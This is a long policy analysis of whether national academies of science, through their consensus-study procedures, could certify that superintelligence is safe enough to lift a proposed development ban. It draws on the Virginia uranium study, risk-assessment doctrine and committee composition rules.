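# National academies of science as judges of whether superintelligence is safe

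## The verdict that is wanted and how national academies reach one

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies want to build it within the coming decade. On October 22, 2025, a group of scientists and other public figures called for a ban on its development, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They wanted the ban lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe, but they did not specify who should announce that agreement. One candidate is a national academy of science, a society of eminent scientists that elects its own members and advises its country's government on scientific questions.

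### The consensus condition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until the work has "strong public buy-in" and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". An academy could help with the demand for scientific consensus, called the consensus condition here, while public buy-in is a matter for polls and elections.

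The statement is one sentence long and specifies no judge, threshold or procedure. It leaves open whether the scientists who count are AI researchers or scientists in general, what share of them makes a consensus broad, how much remaining risk is compatible with "safely", and who could withdraw the verdict if the evidence changed. These gaps are understandable, since the organisers wanted to make opposition to a rush visible (with some 71,000 signatures by their site's count) and were not drafting a law, but a legislature that adopted the condition would have to fill them.

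The signatories themselves might fill them very differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, includes some of their comments. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, wanted science to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, also an AI researcher, described the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures". A committee might one day find safety measures adequate, but one that required AI to be incapable of harming people might never lift the ban, because hardly any technology meets that standard. The release also defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at most tasks but had a few ordinary human-level weaknesses would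 be banned under that definition but might escape the ban under the other.

Scientists would also have to agree before anyone has built superintelligence, because the condition is that developers *will* build it safely. Their agreement would be a forecast about techniques and the people who use them, which tests on existing models could support but not settle.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a form such a prohibition could take as a treaty. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement and its limits on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Governments would therefore make the final decision, but they would still need scientific advice on when the danger had passed.

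### What a national academy is

Congress founded the US National Academy of Sciences during the Civil War through *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences*, which Abraham Lincoln signed on March 3, 1863. The act named the founding members, capped the membership at fifty (a cap since dropped), and left the academy to write its own rules and fill its own vacancies. Scientists still elect their peers to it as an honour for outstanding past contributions to research, according to LabX's *About the National Academy of Sciences*.

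The same charter created the advisory role. The academy must investigate and report on "any subject of science or art" whenever a government department calls on it. The government covers the actual expenses but pays no fee. Both terms remain in the U.S. Code, under *Services to United States Government*. The charter does not oblige the government to ask for advice or to act on it. A request from the Future of Life Institute or an AI company would not trigger the academy's duty to report, although the academy may accept work from private sponsors.

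The National Academy of Sciences now runs its studies jointly with its sister academies for engineering and medicine, under the name National Academies. About 6,000 experts volunteer for their projects each year, and not all of them are elected members. So the people who write an academy's advice only partly overlap with its members.

Britain's counterpart, the Royal Society, also governs itself. Its founding charters date from the 1660s, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *The Royal Society*. Its *Statutes* (2025) require candidates for Fellowship to have made a substantial contribution to natural knowledge, which can include "global scientific leadership". Candidates must also be citizens of a Commonwealth country or Ireland, or have lived and worked in one for at least three years.

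### A US study from request to release

The National Academies' main instrument is the consensus study, in which an appointed expert committee agrees on findings that are then peer reviewed and published in the academy's name. A booklet for new committee members in the *NRC Report Development Procedures*, last revised in 2005, describes the steps, and the National Academies' current web pages still include the main ones.

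Most studies begin with a request from Congress, a federal agency or a foundation, though the institution's volunteer boards also propose topics and then look for funding. Staff and board members agree with the funder on a statement of task, the written question that the study committee must answer in full and may not go beyond. A committee of the governing board then has to approve the task, the plan and the budget. It considers, among other things, whether enough scientific knowledge exists to support a study, and it sometimes refuses. Under current policy, the National Academies will not take on work with an insufficient evidence base, or projects that would require them to make value judgments. A study of superintelligence could plausibly be rejected on either ground before any committee members were appointed.

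The project is funded next, and staff then seek nominations for the committee, according to a 2012 account by the National Academies. Sponsors may suggest members but may not choose them. A committee usually has 10 to 20 members, who serve without pay. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the public then has 20 days to comment on it, as the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* explains. Members disclose their financial ties and public positions, and discuss them in private at the first meeting. If the committee seems unbalanced, the usual remedy is to add members.

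The committee gathers evidence mostly in public sessions, which staff announce in advance, preferably by 14 days. Written material from outsiders goes into a file the public can inspect, with exceptions for classified or proprietary material. The National Academies have no research laboratories. Their committees hear testimony and weigh published research, so a committee on superintelligence would depend mainly on evidence that others had chosen to produce.

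Committees deliberate in private. Within ten days of a closed meeting, the institution posts a short summary of who attended, which topics they discussed and which documents the members had, but not what they concluded. The booklet singles out risk assessment as among the most difficult and controversial work. Committees on risk must separate conclusions based on evidence from those based on informed judgment, and must spell out their assumptions. Members aim for unanimity, but anyone who cannot agree may publish a dissent.

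Once every author is satisfied, the draft goes to report review. The reviewers are experts from outside the committee, and the committee does not know who wrote which comment. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, reviewers consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report answers its statement of task, "not whether they concur with the findings". One or two outside arbiters then check how the committee has responded to the comments. Nobody may release the report or disclose its findings, even to the sponsor, until the review is finished.

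The sponsor then receives the final text but cannot suggest changes. The public receives it too, along with the reviewers' names. From that point the report "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task", according to the standard wording in National Academies reports such as *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

That wording makes the fit with the consensus condition look closer than it is. The consensus in a consensus study is agreement among a committee of 10 to 20 people. The academy's members never vote on it, and no one has to poll the wider field. A committee could agree unanimously that superintelligence would be safe while a large share of AI researchers thought otherwise. A sponsor could get around this by asking the committee to report how far the field agrees, but the answer might well differ from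 what the committee itself thinks.

### The Royal Society's route

The Royal Society sets more of its own agenda. Its governing body, the Council, has a standing committee that "determines and directs" the Society's policy work, according to the Royal Society's *Science Policy Committee*, so a study can start without a request from ministers. According to the Society's older *Science Policy Centre Prospectus*, working groups mix Fellows with outside experts, including economists and social scientists, and Council reviews the major reports. The Society may also call for evidence, as it did for a 2011 study of scientific information and its effect on society, when it invited views from business, government, interest groups and the public, as Research Professional News reported in *Royal Society seeks evidence for inquiry into scientific information* (2011).

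This is close to the American sequence in outline, but an outsider can hold the Society to less of it. The Royal Society's current description of its advisory work, *Advising policy makers*, offers independent advice and "quality assured products" but does not set out the steps that assure the quality. It does not commit the Society to holding a comment period on the members of a working group, summarising closed meetings or naming reviewers. The Council that reviews the work is also the Society's own leadership, whereas the American process brings in outside experts.

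Other British academies have put more in writing. The Academy of Medical Sciences sends its major policy reports to a peer review committee chaired by a Fellow, and then to its Council for approval. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Procedures for the Production and Review of Proactive Academy Reports and Statements*, an older document, allow three weeks for objections to a working group's membership and require review by Fellows whom the academy never names. AI may be so contentious that every Fellow with experience of it has a strong vested interest. For such subjects, the *Procedures* suggest that the academy could appoint a working group with no relevant expertise and have it take evidence from experts, much as a House of Lords committee would.

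### Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Federal law sets part of the American procedure, and that law came out of a dispute about laboratory animals. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the US government to meet in public, keep detailed minutes and open their documents. The National Academy of Sciences maintained that the Act did not cover its committees, and in 1975 a federal court agreed. Animal welfare groups later sued for access to the closed meetings of a 16-member academy committee that was revising the standard guide to the care of laboratory animals. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the groups. The academy's charter makes it a private corporation, but the court considered it "quasi-public" because Congress had created it to advise the government and the government paid its expenses. The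 court therefore held that the Act covered the committee.

The academy had argued that it would lose some independence because the Act involves government officials in overseeing committees, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case that November, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Within weeks, Congress removed the academy's committees from the Act's definition of an advisory committee, and the U.S. Code (2024) still excludes them. In exchange, Congress added Section 15, which gives the academy a lighter set of duties.

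The U.S. Code's current *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* requires the academy to publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints to a committee and to let the public comment on them. The academy must make its best efforts to keep the membership fairly balanced and free of relevant conflicts of interest, and must promptly disclose any conflict it considers unavoidable. No agency may manage or control the committee. The academy must open its evidence-gathering meetings, publish brief summaries of the others, release the final report, and then name the principal outside reviewers. Exemptions cover secret and other protected material.

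Under Section 15, federal agencies may not use a committee's advice if the committee breaks these rules. That is a real penalty for a study meant to inform a federal decision, but the protection has limits. The academy itself decides what counts as fair balance. The section also covers only committees that the academy creates under an agreement with a federal agency, so a study of superintelligence funded by a foundation would fall outside it, and the academy's own policies would have to provide the safeguards. And an agency may still ignore advice from a committee that follows all the rules.

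A national academy therefore has a working procedure for issuing a scientific finding in its own name, and the consensus condition needs someone to issue one. Whether an academy is suited to that role depends on whether it could reach a verdict on superintelligence, given how little direct evidence there may be, whether the verdict would be right, and whether anyone would act on it, including companies and governments that never asked for it.

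## Writing the question: sponsors and the statement of task

A National Academies committee may answer only the question in its statement of task. The people who write that question therefore decide, before the committee exists, much of what an academy could conclude about superintelligence.

### Agreeing the task

Almost anyone with money can propose a study to the National Academies, but only the federal government can require one. Under the institution's policy, a study should also have "a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on our advice".

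The National Academies says that the draft task often changes during the governing board's review, and that the board occasionally refuses a study because it considers the question badly framed or outside the institution's remit. The agreed wording then guides the choice of committee members. A task about techniques for controlling AI would call for machine-learning researchers, while one about how much risk to accept would also need ethicists, economists and lawyers.

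The National Academies enforce the statement of task through report review. Reviewers receive the task along with the draft and check that the committee has stayed within both the task and its own expertise. If a committee asked to study control techniques added a chapter on whether to ban superintelligence, it would probably have to cut the chapter. A committee also can't rewrite a bad question on its own halfway through the study, because substantive changes need internal approval and the agreement of every sponsor. Any one sponsor could therefore block a change that would broaden the task.

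### The Virginia uranium study

Virginia once asked the National Academies a question much like the one in the consensus condition. In 1978, exploration uncovered a large uranium deposit at Coles Hill, in the south of the state, and in 1982 Virginia banned uranium mining. The ban, set out in the Code of Virginia's *Uranium mining permit applications*, bars state agencies from accepting any application "until a program for permitting uranium mining is established by statute". The Wise County Circuit Court's *Virginia Uranium v. Commonwealth* (2020) describes the original measure as a temporary moratorium while the state worked out how to mine safely.

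Two local families formed a company, Virginia Uranium, in 2007 to explore the deposit again. The following year the Virginia Coal and Energy Commission, an advisory body made up mostly of state legislators, called for an independent study and set up a subcommittee to vet its terms. The subcommittee held public hearings over six months before it adopted a scope for the study in May 2009. That August the commission's chairman wrote to the National Research Council, then the National Academies' operating arm, to request a study of "whether uranium can be mined and milled safely" in Virginia. The council's *Uranium Mining in Virginia* (2012) includes his letter as an appendix, along with one from the governor, who also hoped the council would determine whether safe mining was possible.

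The task they got was more cautious. The final version, on the National Academies' *Uranium Mining in Virginia* project page, has 12 points, ranging from the health of miners to trends in the uranium market. The study was meant to help the state decide whether mining could be safe, but it was not to recommend whether to permit mining or to assess any specific site, although Coles Hill was the only deposit in Virginia that looked worth mining. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, attributed the ban on recommendations to the legislature. But the ban was already in the draft that the council attached to its conditional approval in November 2009, after informal talks between the two sides, so either of them may have wanted it.

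Virginia Uranium agreed to pay for the study. In its approval letter, the National Research Council (2009) treated the legislative commission as the sponsor and planned to sign a contract only with Virginia Tech, the state university that would pass on the company's money. The company had proposed to pay in instalments, which worried the governing board. A funder who pays in stages can stop when it dislikes the direction of the work. The council therefore wanted a guarantee of full funding, conditional only on delivery of the agreed products. *Uranium study gets green light* (Davis, 2010) put the cost at $1.4 million. *McDonnell to recommend further study of uranium mining in Southside Virginia* (The Washington Post, 2012) reported that critics still called the study tainted. The National Academies' own project page lists Virginia Uranium as a sponsor beside the university.

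The National Research Council committee released its findings on December 19, 2011. It expected modern practices to reduce environmental harm substantially in the near to moderate term but was much less sure about the long term. Tailings, the waste left after processing, can contaminate their surroundings for thousands of years, and there were few data on whether modern storage would contain them. Almost all US uranium mining had been in drier regions, and Virginia had essentially no experience of regulating it. The committee concluded that if the state lifted the ban, there would be "steep hurdles to be surmounted" before mining could start with adequate protection for workers, the public and the environment.

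When the committee's chair, Paul Locke, presented the report, legislators pressed him for more than it said. One asked whether the state should see a mining plan before it lifted the ban, and Locke replied that this was a policy question for the legislature. When another complained about the report's "somewhat schizophrenic tone", Locke explained that the committee had tried to address every question in its task while avoiding the areas that were off-limits. He and the study's director also declined to give personal opinions on whether mining would be good for Virginia, according to the Virginia Coal and Energy Commission (2013).

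The wording of the task also caused a less obvious problem. The subcommittee had commissioned a separate economic study, which forecast a net gain of about $135 million a year if the mine stayed within federal pollution limits. An economist at the firm that wrote it acknowledged that no mill follows federal standards completely. The academy's committee might have looked into how often mills broke the limits, but it did not review the permits or monitoring records of individual facilities, partly because of how its task was worded. So neither study tested the forecast's assumption that the mine would stay within the limits. A study of superintelligence could go wrong in the same way if its task covered safety techniques but not whether developers would use them.

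Both supporters and opponents of uranium mining said the report supported their position. Virginia Uranium's *National Academy of Sciences Study Provides 'Road Map' for Virginia* (2011) presented it as a guide to running "the world's safest uranium mine", while an opposing group published the Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAS Report Validates Major Environmental, Health Concerns Raised by Uranium Mining Opponents*. An attempt to overturn the state's mining ban followed in 2013, according to Cardinal News' *11 years ago a national study warned against mining uranium in Virginia* (2023), but the legislature kept the ban. In *Supreme court decision helps keep drinking water safe* (2019), state senator Surovell attributed this to the environmental risk, especially to drinking water, and strong local opposition, and did not mention the academy's study.

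The company then sued, but in June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not override the ban (SCOTUSblog, *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*). A state judge also upheld the ban in 2020, and it was still in the state code in July 2026, 44 years after legislators passed it as a temporary measure.

A report without a verdict tends to leave the existing rule in place, though it would be too much to credit the academy's Virginia study with keeping the ban there in place. A similar report on superintelligence would in effect extend a ban if one were already in force, and would otherwise let development go on.

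### Three limits on accepted work

A superintelligence study would run into at least three of the limits that the National Academies now set on the work they accept.

The rule against work with an insufficient evidence base is the most obvious obstacle. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no record of accidents or of anyone controlling it. The Virginia committee was also judging something that did not exist yet, but it could visit working mines in Saskatchewan and read decades of research on lung cancer in miners. Even so, it found no site that matched Virginia's conditions. An AI committee would have tests on existing models, some theory and expert forecasts. That is probably too little for a finding that superintelligence will be safe, though it is probably enough for a study of what researchers know, because the policy sets no threshold for sufficiency and under the review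 guidelines authors should acknowledge gaps.

The National Academies also refuse work that appears to be advocacy or to have a foregone conclusion. That would exclude a study designed to end a ban or to keep one. An honest question could also fail this test if someone asked it too early. As long as researchers as prominent as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are calling for a prohibition, a committee could hardly report that scientists broadly agree superintelligence will be safe, and everyone would know this before the committee met.

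The rule about value judgments is looser. The policy is only to "avoid" projects that require them, and the review guidelines allow a committee to base conclusions on values if it says so and gives its reasons. "Safely" involves a value judgment because someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, a decision many people would leave to elected governments. A sponsor could make that decision itself by naming a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe in the task. But the committee would then need to estimate the risk well enough to compare it with that number, and the evidence may not support such an estimate.

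### Three possible tasks

Suppose Congress had passed a ban that included the consensus condition, and wanted advice on whether to lift the ban. It might first ask a committee to "assess the state of knowledge on controlling superintelligence", which is the easiest request to approve. The committee could describe which control methods researchers have tried on current models, how well they worked, and how far the results might carry over to more capable systems. It could also report that no known method would be reliable, if the evidence supported that. But the request would not allow it to recommend keeping or lifting the ban. A finding that no method would be reliable could discredit a claim of consensus, but if the findings were favourable, Congress would still have to decide whether good methods amounted to safety.

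Alternatively, Congress could ask the committee to "identify the conditions under which it could be built safely". The 2020 international commission on heritable human genome editing had a roughly similar task. A report on superintelligence could list the tests a system must pass, the security measures required, and the powers regulators would need. It could not certify that any developer had met those conditions, so another body would have to check. The wording also assumes that suitable conditions exist, and reviewers would expect the committee to answer the question as written even if its members doubted this. Adding "if any" after "conditions" would fix the problem.

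Only a third version addresses the consensus condition directly: "determine whether there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe". This is a question about scientists' opinions, and a committee could answer it with a clear yes or no. The committee would probably need to run a survey, and collecting original data may require additional review under National Academies policy. Congress would also have to define "broad scientific consensus" or leave that to the committee. The committee could not add its own view of whether the scientists are right, so it might have to report a consensus its members considered mistaken.

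None of these tasks lets an academy declare in its own name that superintelligence will be safe. A task requiring such a declaration would be the most useful to Congress and the least likely to win approval. The best compromise is probably to combine the first and third tasks, to show readers what scientists believe and how much evidence they have for it.

### Who pays, and what they might want

Each likely sponsor would have its own reasons to prefer one wording over another.

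| Sponsor | Power to act on the answer | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Could pass, keep or repeal a ban | The majority's framing, and a deadline that suits the legislative calendar |
| A federal agency | Could act within its existing powers | Questions that fit its mission and spare its current policies |
| AI companies | Could change their own conduct | Narrow technical questions that take it for granted that someone will build superintelligence |
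| A foundation | None directly | The cause that led it to offer the money |
| The academy's own funds | None directly | The priorities of the academy's leaders, including their wish to protect its reputation |

The concern about wording also arises in health research. A National Academies workshop covered ways funders can affect results, including through a study's scope and specific questions, according to *National Academies report examines sponsor influence on health research*, an account by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the subject. Even a public sponsor can distort a study without meaning to. Virginia wanted its report in time for the 2011–2012 legislative session, and Locke wrote in the preface to the National Research Council report that "a very tight time limit" ruled out a technically dense treatment. He later told legislators that with another six months the committee would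 have visited some uranium mines in Utah and Arizona.

The National Academies reply that sponsors control neither the committee's membership nor its text, and that the published report names them. They also assess whether a sponsor is suitable, and try to avoid any that people may see as advocates for a particular policy. That would count against the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a ban, and against an AI company lobbying against one. It might also have counted against Virginia Uranium, which wanted the mining ban lifted.

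The Virginia case suggests that these safeguards protect a study's conclusions fairly well, since the committee warned of steep hurdles even though a mining company paid for the study. The safeguards do less to protect the question, because the governing board reviews a task that the sponsor has already helped to write, and an important omission is not among the board's listed grounds for refusal. An academy can avoid outside sponsors by paying for a study itself, as the National Academies did for a review of climate science in 2025, but then no decision maker has asked for the answer or promised to use it.

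For superintelligence, Congress would probably be the best sponsor, since it could act on any of the three reports. It could also follow the most open part of Virginia's procedure by holding public hearings on the wording before it sent the request. Critics of the AI companies and critics of a ban could then object to anything the task left out while it could still be added.

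## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The word "safely" in the consensus condition covers two judgments. A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. An acceptable-risk judgment is a decision about how much of that risk to take in return for the benefits. Two people could both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and still disagree about going ahead, in a way that more evidence would not resolve, because one of them cares more about, say, faster medical progress or less about future generations.

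### Two reports on science and values

At the start of the 1980s, after bitter disputes over how federal agencies had regulated saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked whether to move risk assessment from the regulators to a separate body. The National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* defines risk assessment as using the available facts to describe what a hazard does to people's health. Assessors identify the hazard, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and then describe the overall risk and its uncertainties. In risk management, regulators combine that description with engineering, economic, social and political concerns to choose what to do.

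The Red Book committee told agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but it advised against giving the assessments to a separate body. It thought this would make assessments less responsive to what regulators needed and would not fix the basic problem, a lack of good data. If an academy estimated the risk of superintelligence and Congress decided what to do about it, the two jobs would be further apart than the committee thought wise for chemicals. The committee did want independent scientists to review the agencies' major assessments, which is a smaller role than producing them.

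Thirteen years later, a second committee's report, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), rejected as too simple the idea that scientists can finish an analysis and then summarise it for the people who decide. It recommended that analysis and deliberation alternate, with the affected public involved from the start, including in the choice of what to study. Otherwise experts may answer a question that few people were asking. The government spent heavily studying whether radioactive material would leak from a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Many technical experts came to think the site potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. Some of the objections were about fairness, which the leakage studies did not address. Nevada had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site.

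A dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, is closer to the situation with AI. Neighbours worried that if the definitive risk analysis waited for test burns, so much money would already have gone into the plant that the government could not refuse it. The risk assessments never addressed this concern. A study of superintelligence that waited for tests on ever more capable models would invite the same complaint.

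The 1996 committee was interested in public participation, but it also wrote that scientists "cannot and should not be expected to make decisions that involve societal values". For example, analysis cannot show whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Scientists may be unable to provide even the estimate. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Testing this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice.

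His other main example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could combine the known failure rates of components to estimate about one accident in ten million years of operation. But they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail, and checking the estimate directly would have meant running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. An AI committee would be worse off, because it would have no failure rates for the components of a superintelligence, and nobody could collect statistics on a catastrophe that killed everyone.

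Weinberg also classed questions of value, and most predictions about what particular people will do, as trans-scientific. The word "safely" raises both kinds of question, because the answer depends on how a few developers behave and on what risk is worth taking. A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed up questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction affects how long a ban might last, because researchers may eventually learn how reliably a control method works on a given kind of model. A ban that depended on such findings could be temporary, but one that depended on measuring the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe could be permanent.

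According to Weinberg, scientists in these cases owe the public a clear account of where the science ends. He admitted that people with a position to protect find this hard. In the dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. For trans-scientific questions he therefore preferred adversarial hearings, in which experts on opposing sides face cross-examination before a board. A National Academies committee, by contrast, deliberates in private and tries to agree.

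### Values inside the estimate

The usual objection to the Red Book's distinction is that values have already shaped the estimate itself. *Understanding Risk* makes much of this case. Risk analysts usually start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that an activity has no effect until the data show one, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the activity. The consensus condition puts that burden on whoever wants to build superintelligence, so a committee that followed ordinary statistical practice could reverse it without noticing.

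Risk estimates also depend on the choice of model. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. If cancer risk rises in a straight line with the dose, one form of dioxin is among the most carcinogenic chemicals known. Under another assumption that fit the same data, dioxin could be much less dangerous. About a billion dollars of research had not settled which assumption was right. A committee assessing AI would similarly have to choose whether to assume that methods that control today's AI models will keep working on far more capable ones.

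Even the way a committee combines its members' estimates can hide a choice of this kind. Suppose nine members of a ten-person committee put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 1.1%. A committee that reported the median would in effect be choosing to give little weight to the one alarmed member. That choice might be reasonable, but it does not follow from the evidence about AI.

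The National Research Council's Red Book had anticipated much of this. It accepted that assessors make policy choices whenever data are lacking, and called these choices "risk assessment policy". It recommended that agencies write guidelines in advance that said which assumption to use in which situation, such as which mathematical model to apply when estimating the effects of low doses from those of high ones. Assessors would also explain their choices in writing. Values would still influence the assessments, but people could see and debate them, and assessors would be less free to choose assumptions that favored a particular result.

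Defenders of the distinction can also point out that two things may differ even when the line between them is blurred. Choosing a cautious dose model is not the same as deciding that ten extra cancers a year are acceptable in exchange for a cheap preservative. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, applied the distinction when it set exposure limits for toxic substances. A working group considered the scientific evidence, and where it could not identify a safe level, a separate committee weighed the health risk against the cost of reducing it. Representatives of employers and employees sat on both.

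This reply seems right about the value of the distinction, but its remedy suits chemicals better than superintelligence. An agency assesses many chemicals, so it can write a rule without knowing which products the rule will hurt. Superintelligence is a single case, and whoever wrote the guidelines would have a fair idea which assumptions led to which verdict. A committee could at least publish its estimate under several sets of assumptions, so readers could see how much each assumption affected the result.

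### An example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a committee put the chance of superintelligence killing everyone at between 0.1% and 1% over ten years. Spread evenly, that is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Because the catastrophe would kill everyone, this is also each person's yearly risk of dying in it.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives limits for comparison. When a risk is imposed on members of the public for the wider good, it treats an annual chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it brings benefits and the people responsible have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

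The committee's lowest figure is therefore exactly at the limit, and its highest is ten times the limit. The chance of catastrophe would have to fall to about 0.001% over ten years to count as broadly acceptable. HSE stresses that these are guidelines and that actual risks are usually far lower. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from using gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million.

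Limits on individual risk also understate a harm that strikes everyone at once. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people ran a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of dying every year, about 800,000 would die annually, but the survivors could find out why and do something about it. Suppose instead that there were a single 1 in 10,000 chance each year of everybody dying together. The individual risk and the average number of deaths would be the same, but if it happened, there would be no survivors to correct the mistake and no later generations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits on the misuse of AI on expected harm, which would also be the same in both cases if it counted only present lives.

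HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Read literally, this would permit a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction, since 8 billion deaths are also "50 or more". HSE refers to techniques for adjusting the limit to other death tolls. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. The committee's lowest estimate would be 80 million times that limit.

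That figure is not a usable standard. HSE applies the 50-death limit directly only to major industrial installations, and no study could demonstrate a probability that small. But the calculation suggests that the argument over the limit may matter more than the one over the estimate. The committee's highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of ten, while two ways of extending the same British guidance give limits that differ by a factor of many millions. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely, and someone who put human extinction in that category would reject any probability above zero.

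### Three ways to divide the work

The academy could provide only the risk estimate and let elected politicians decide whether the risk is acceptable. This fits the 1996 committee's view that scientists should not make the value-laden choices. Voters can remove legislators who accept too much risk, but not academy members. But until Congress acted, nobody would have declared superintelligence safe, so the consensus condition would remain unmet. Politicians could also quote whichever end of the range they liked, and "0.1%" sounds small without a comparison.

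Alternatively, a legislature could set a maximum risk and ask the academy whether the risk from superintelligence falls below it. The public would get a usable answer, and politicians would be responsible for the value judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar order in standard risk management, where an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. Setting the limit first makes it harder to change once the result is known.

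But the limit would make the exact estimate matter much more. If Congress chose 0.5% over ten years, the range given by the committee in the example would extend above and below the limit, and in the ten-person case the verdict would depend on whether the committee used the median or the mean. Congress would have to say in advance which figure counts, perhaps the upper end of the range. No major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds now in use as largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help in making biological weapons. Developers have not necessarily set clear limits themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 7% for how well it had set a risk tolerance.

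The academy could also choose the limit itself. Legislators may prefer not to put a number on an acceptable chance of human extinction, and experts have set limits on risk before. *Bounding the Black Box* attributes aviation's target of one in a billion for failures to expert consensus. HSE also chose its own limits, but it drew on long consultation and a political decision. It based its limit for 50 deaths on the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. An academy has no ministers above it, and it elects members for their research, which gives them no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. A committee that both estimated the risk and set the limit would also find it hard to show that it hadn't chosen the limit to fit its estimate.

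The second arrangement is the best of these if Congress is willing to set a numerical limit on the risk and say how to treat uncertainty. If it isn't, the academy should only estimate the risk, because a limit it chose itself would look like a scientific finding when it was a preference.

The exact limit would matter less if the risk fell far enough. Weinberg described a dispute over rules that let people near American nuclear plants receive an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year. Scientists could not establish whether such a low dose was harmful. The controversy eased once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less. A similar improvement in methods for controlling AI could bring the estimated risk below most of the limits legislators might plausibly choose, so they would not have to agree first on which limit was right.

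## Choosing the committee: elected members and AI expertise

In a National Academies study, a committee of 10 to 20 people would judge whether methods for controlling AI had improved enough to meet a safety limit. Most of the committee's members might not belong to an academy.

### Members and volunteers

The volunteers who write an academy's reports need not be elected members. Existing members nominate and vote on new ones, who normally stay members for life, as the National Academies explain. For each new committee, by contrast, staff issue a call for experts, according to the National Academies' *Contribute Expertise*. The people they choose serve as individuals and do not represent any organisation or interest group, according to the National Academy of Engineering. One National Academies computing project, for example, included James Kurose, an elected member who studies computer networks,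 and Ece Kamar, an AI researcher who is not a member.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) lists five things to consider when choosing a committee. Academy membership is listed last, and the policy sets no quota for it. The others are the expertise the task requires, the range of perspectives, the members' objectivity, and their diversity in such respects as age, ethnic origin and type of employer. The policy also calls for committees that reflect the communities with a stake in the outcome, which no committee on superintelligence could fully do because everyone has a stake.

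Objectivity would probably cause the most argument, because so many AI experts have already taken a public position. The policy allows members with strong views if new learning could still change their minds, though the academy may need to add others who disagree with them. Read this way, it would let Yoshua Bengio serve despite his support for a prohibition, but it would exclude anyone who was sure that nobody could ever control a superintelligence or that it would be harmless. Staff could ask each candidate what evidence would change their view, and be wary of anyone who had no answer. Members must also disclose their public positions from the past five years, so readers could at least see what views each of them started with.

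### How many members work on AI

After its April 2026 election, the National Academy of Sciences had 2,705 members and 557 nonvoting international members. Between 80 and 90 of these roughly 3,260 people (less than 3%) belong primarily to the section for computer and information sciences. By a rough count, about a dozen people in that group work mainly on AI, even counting robotics and computer vision.

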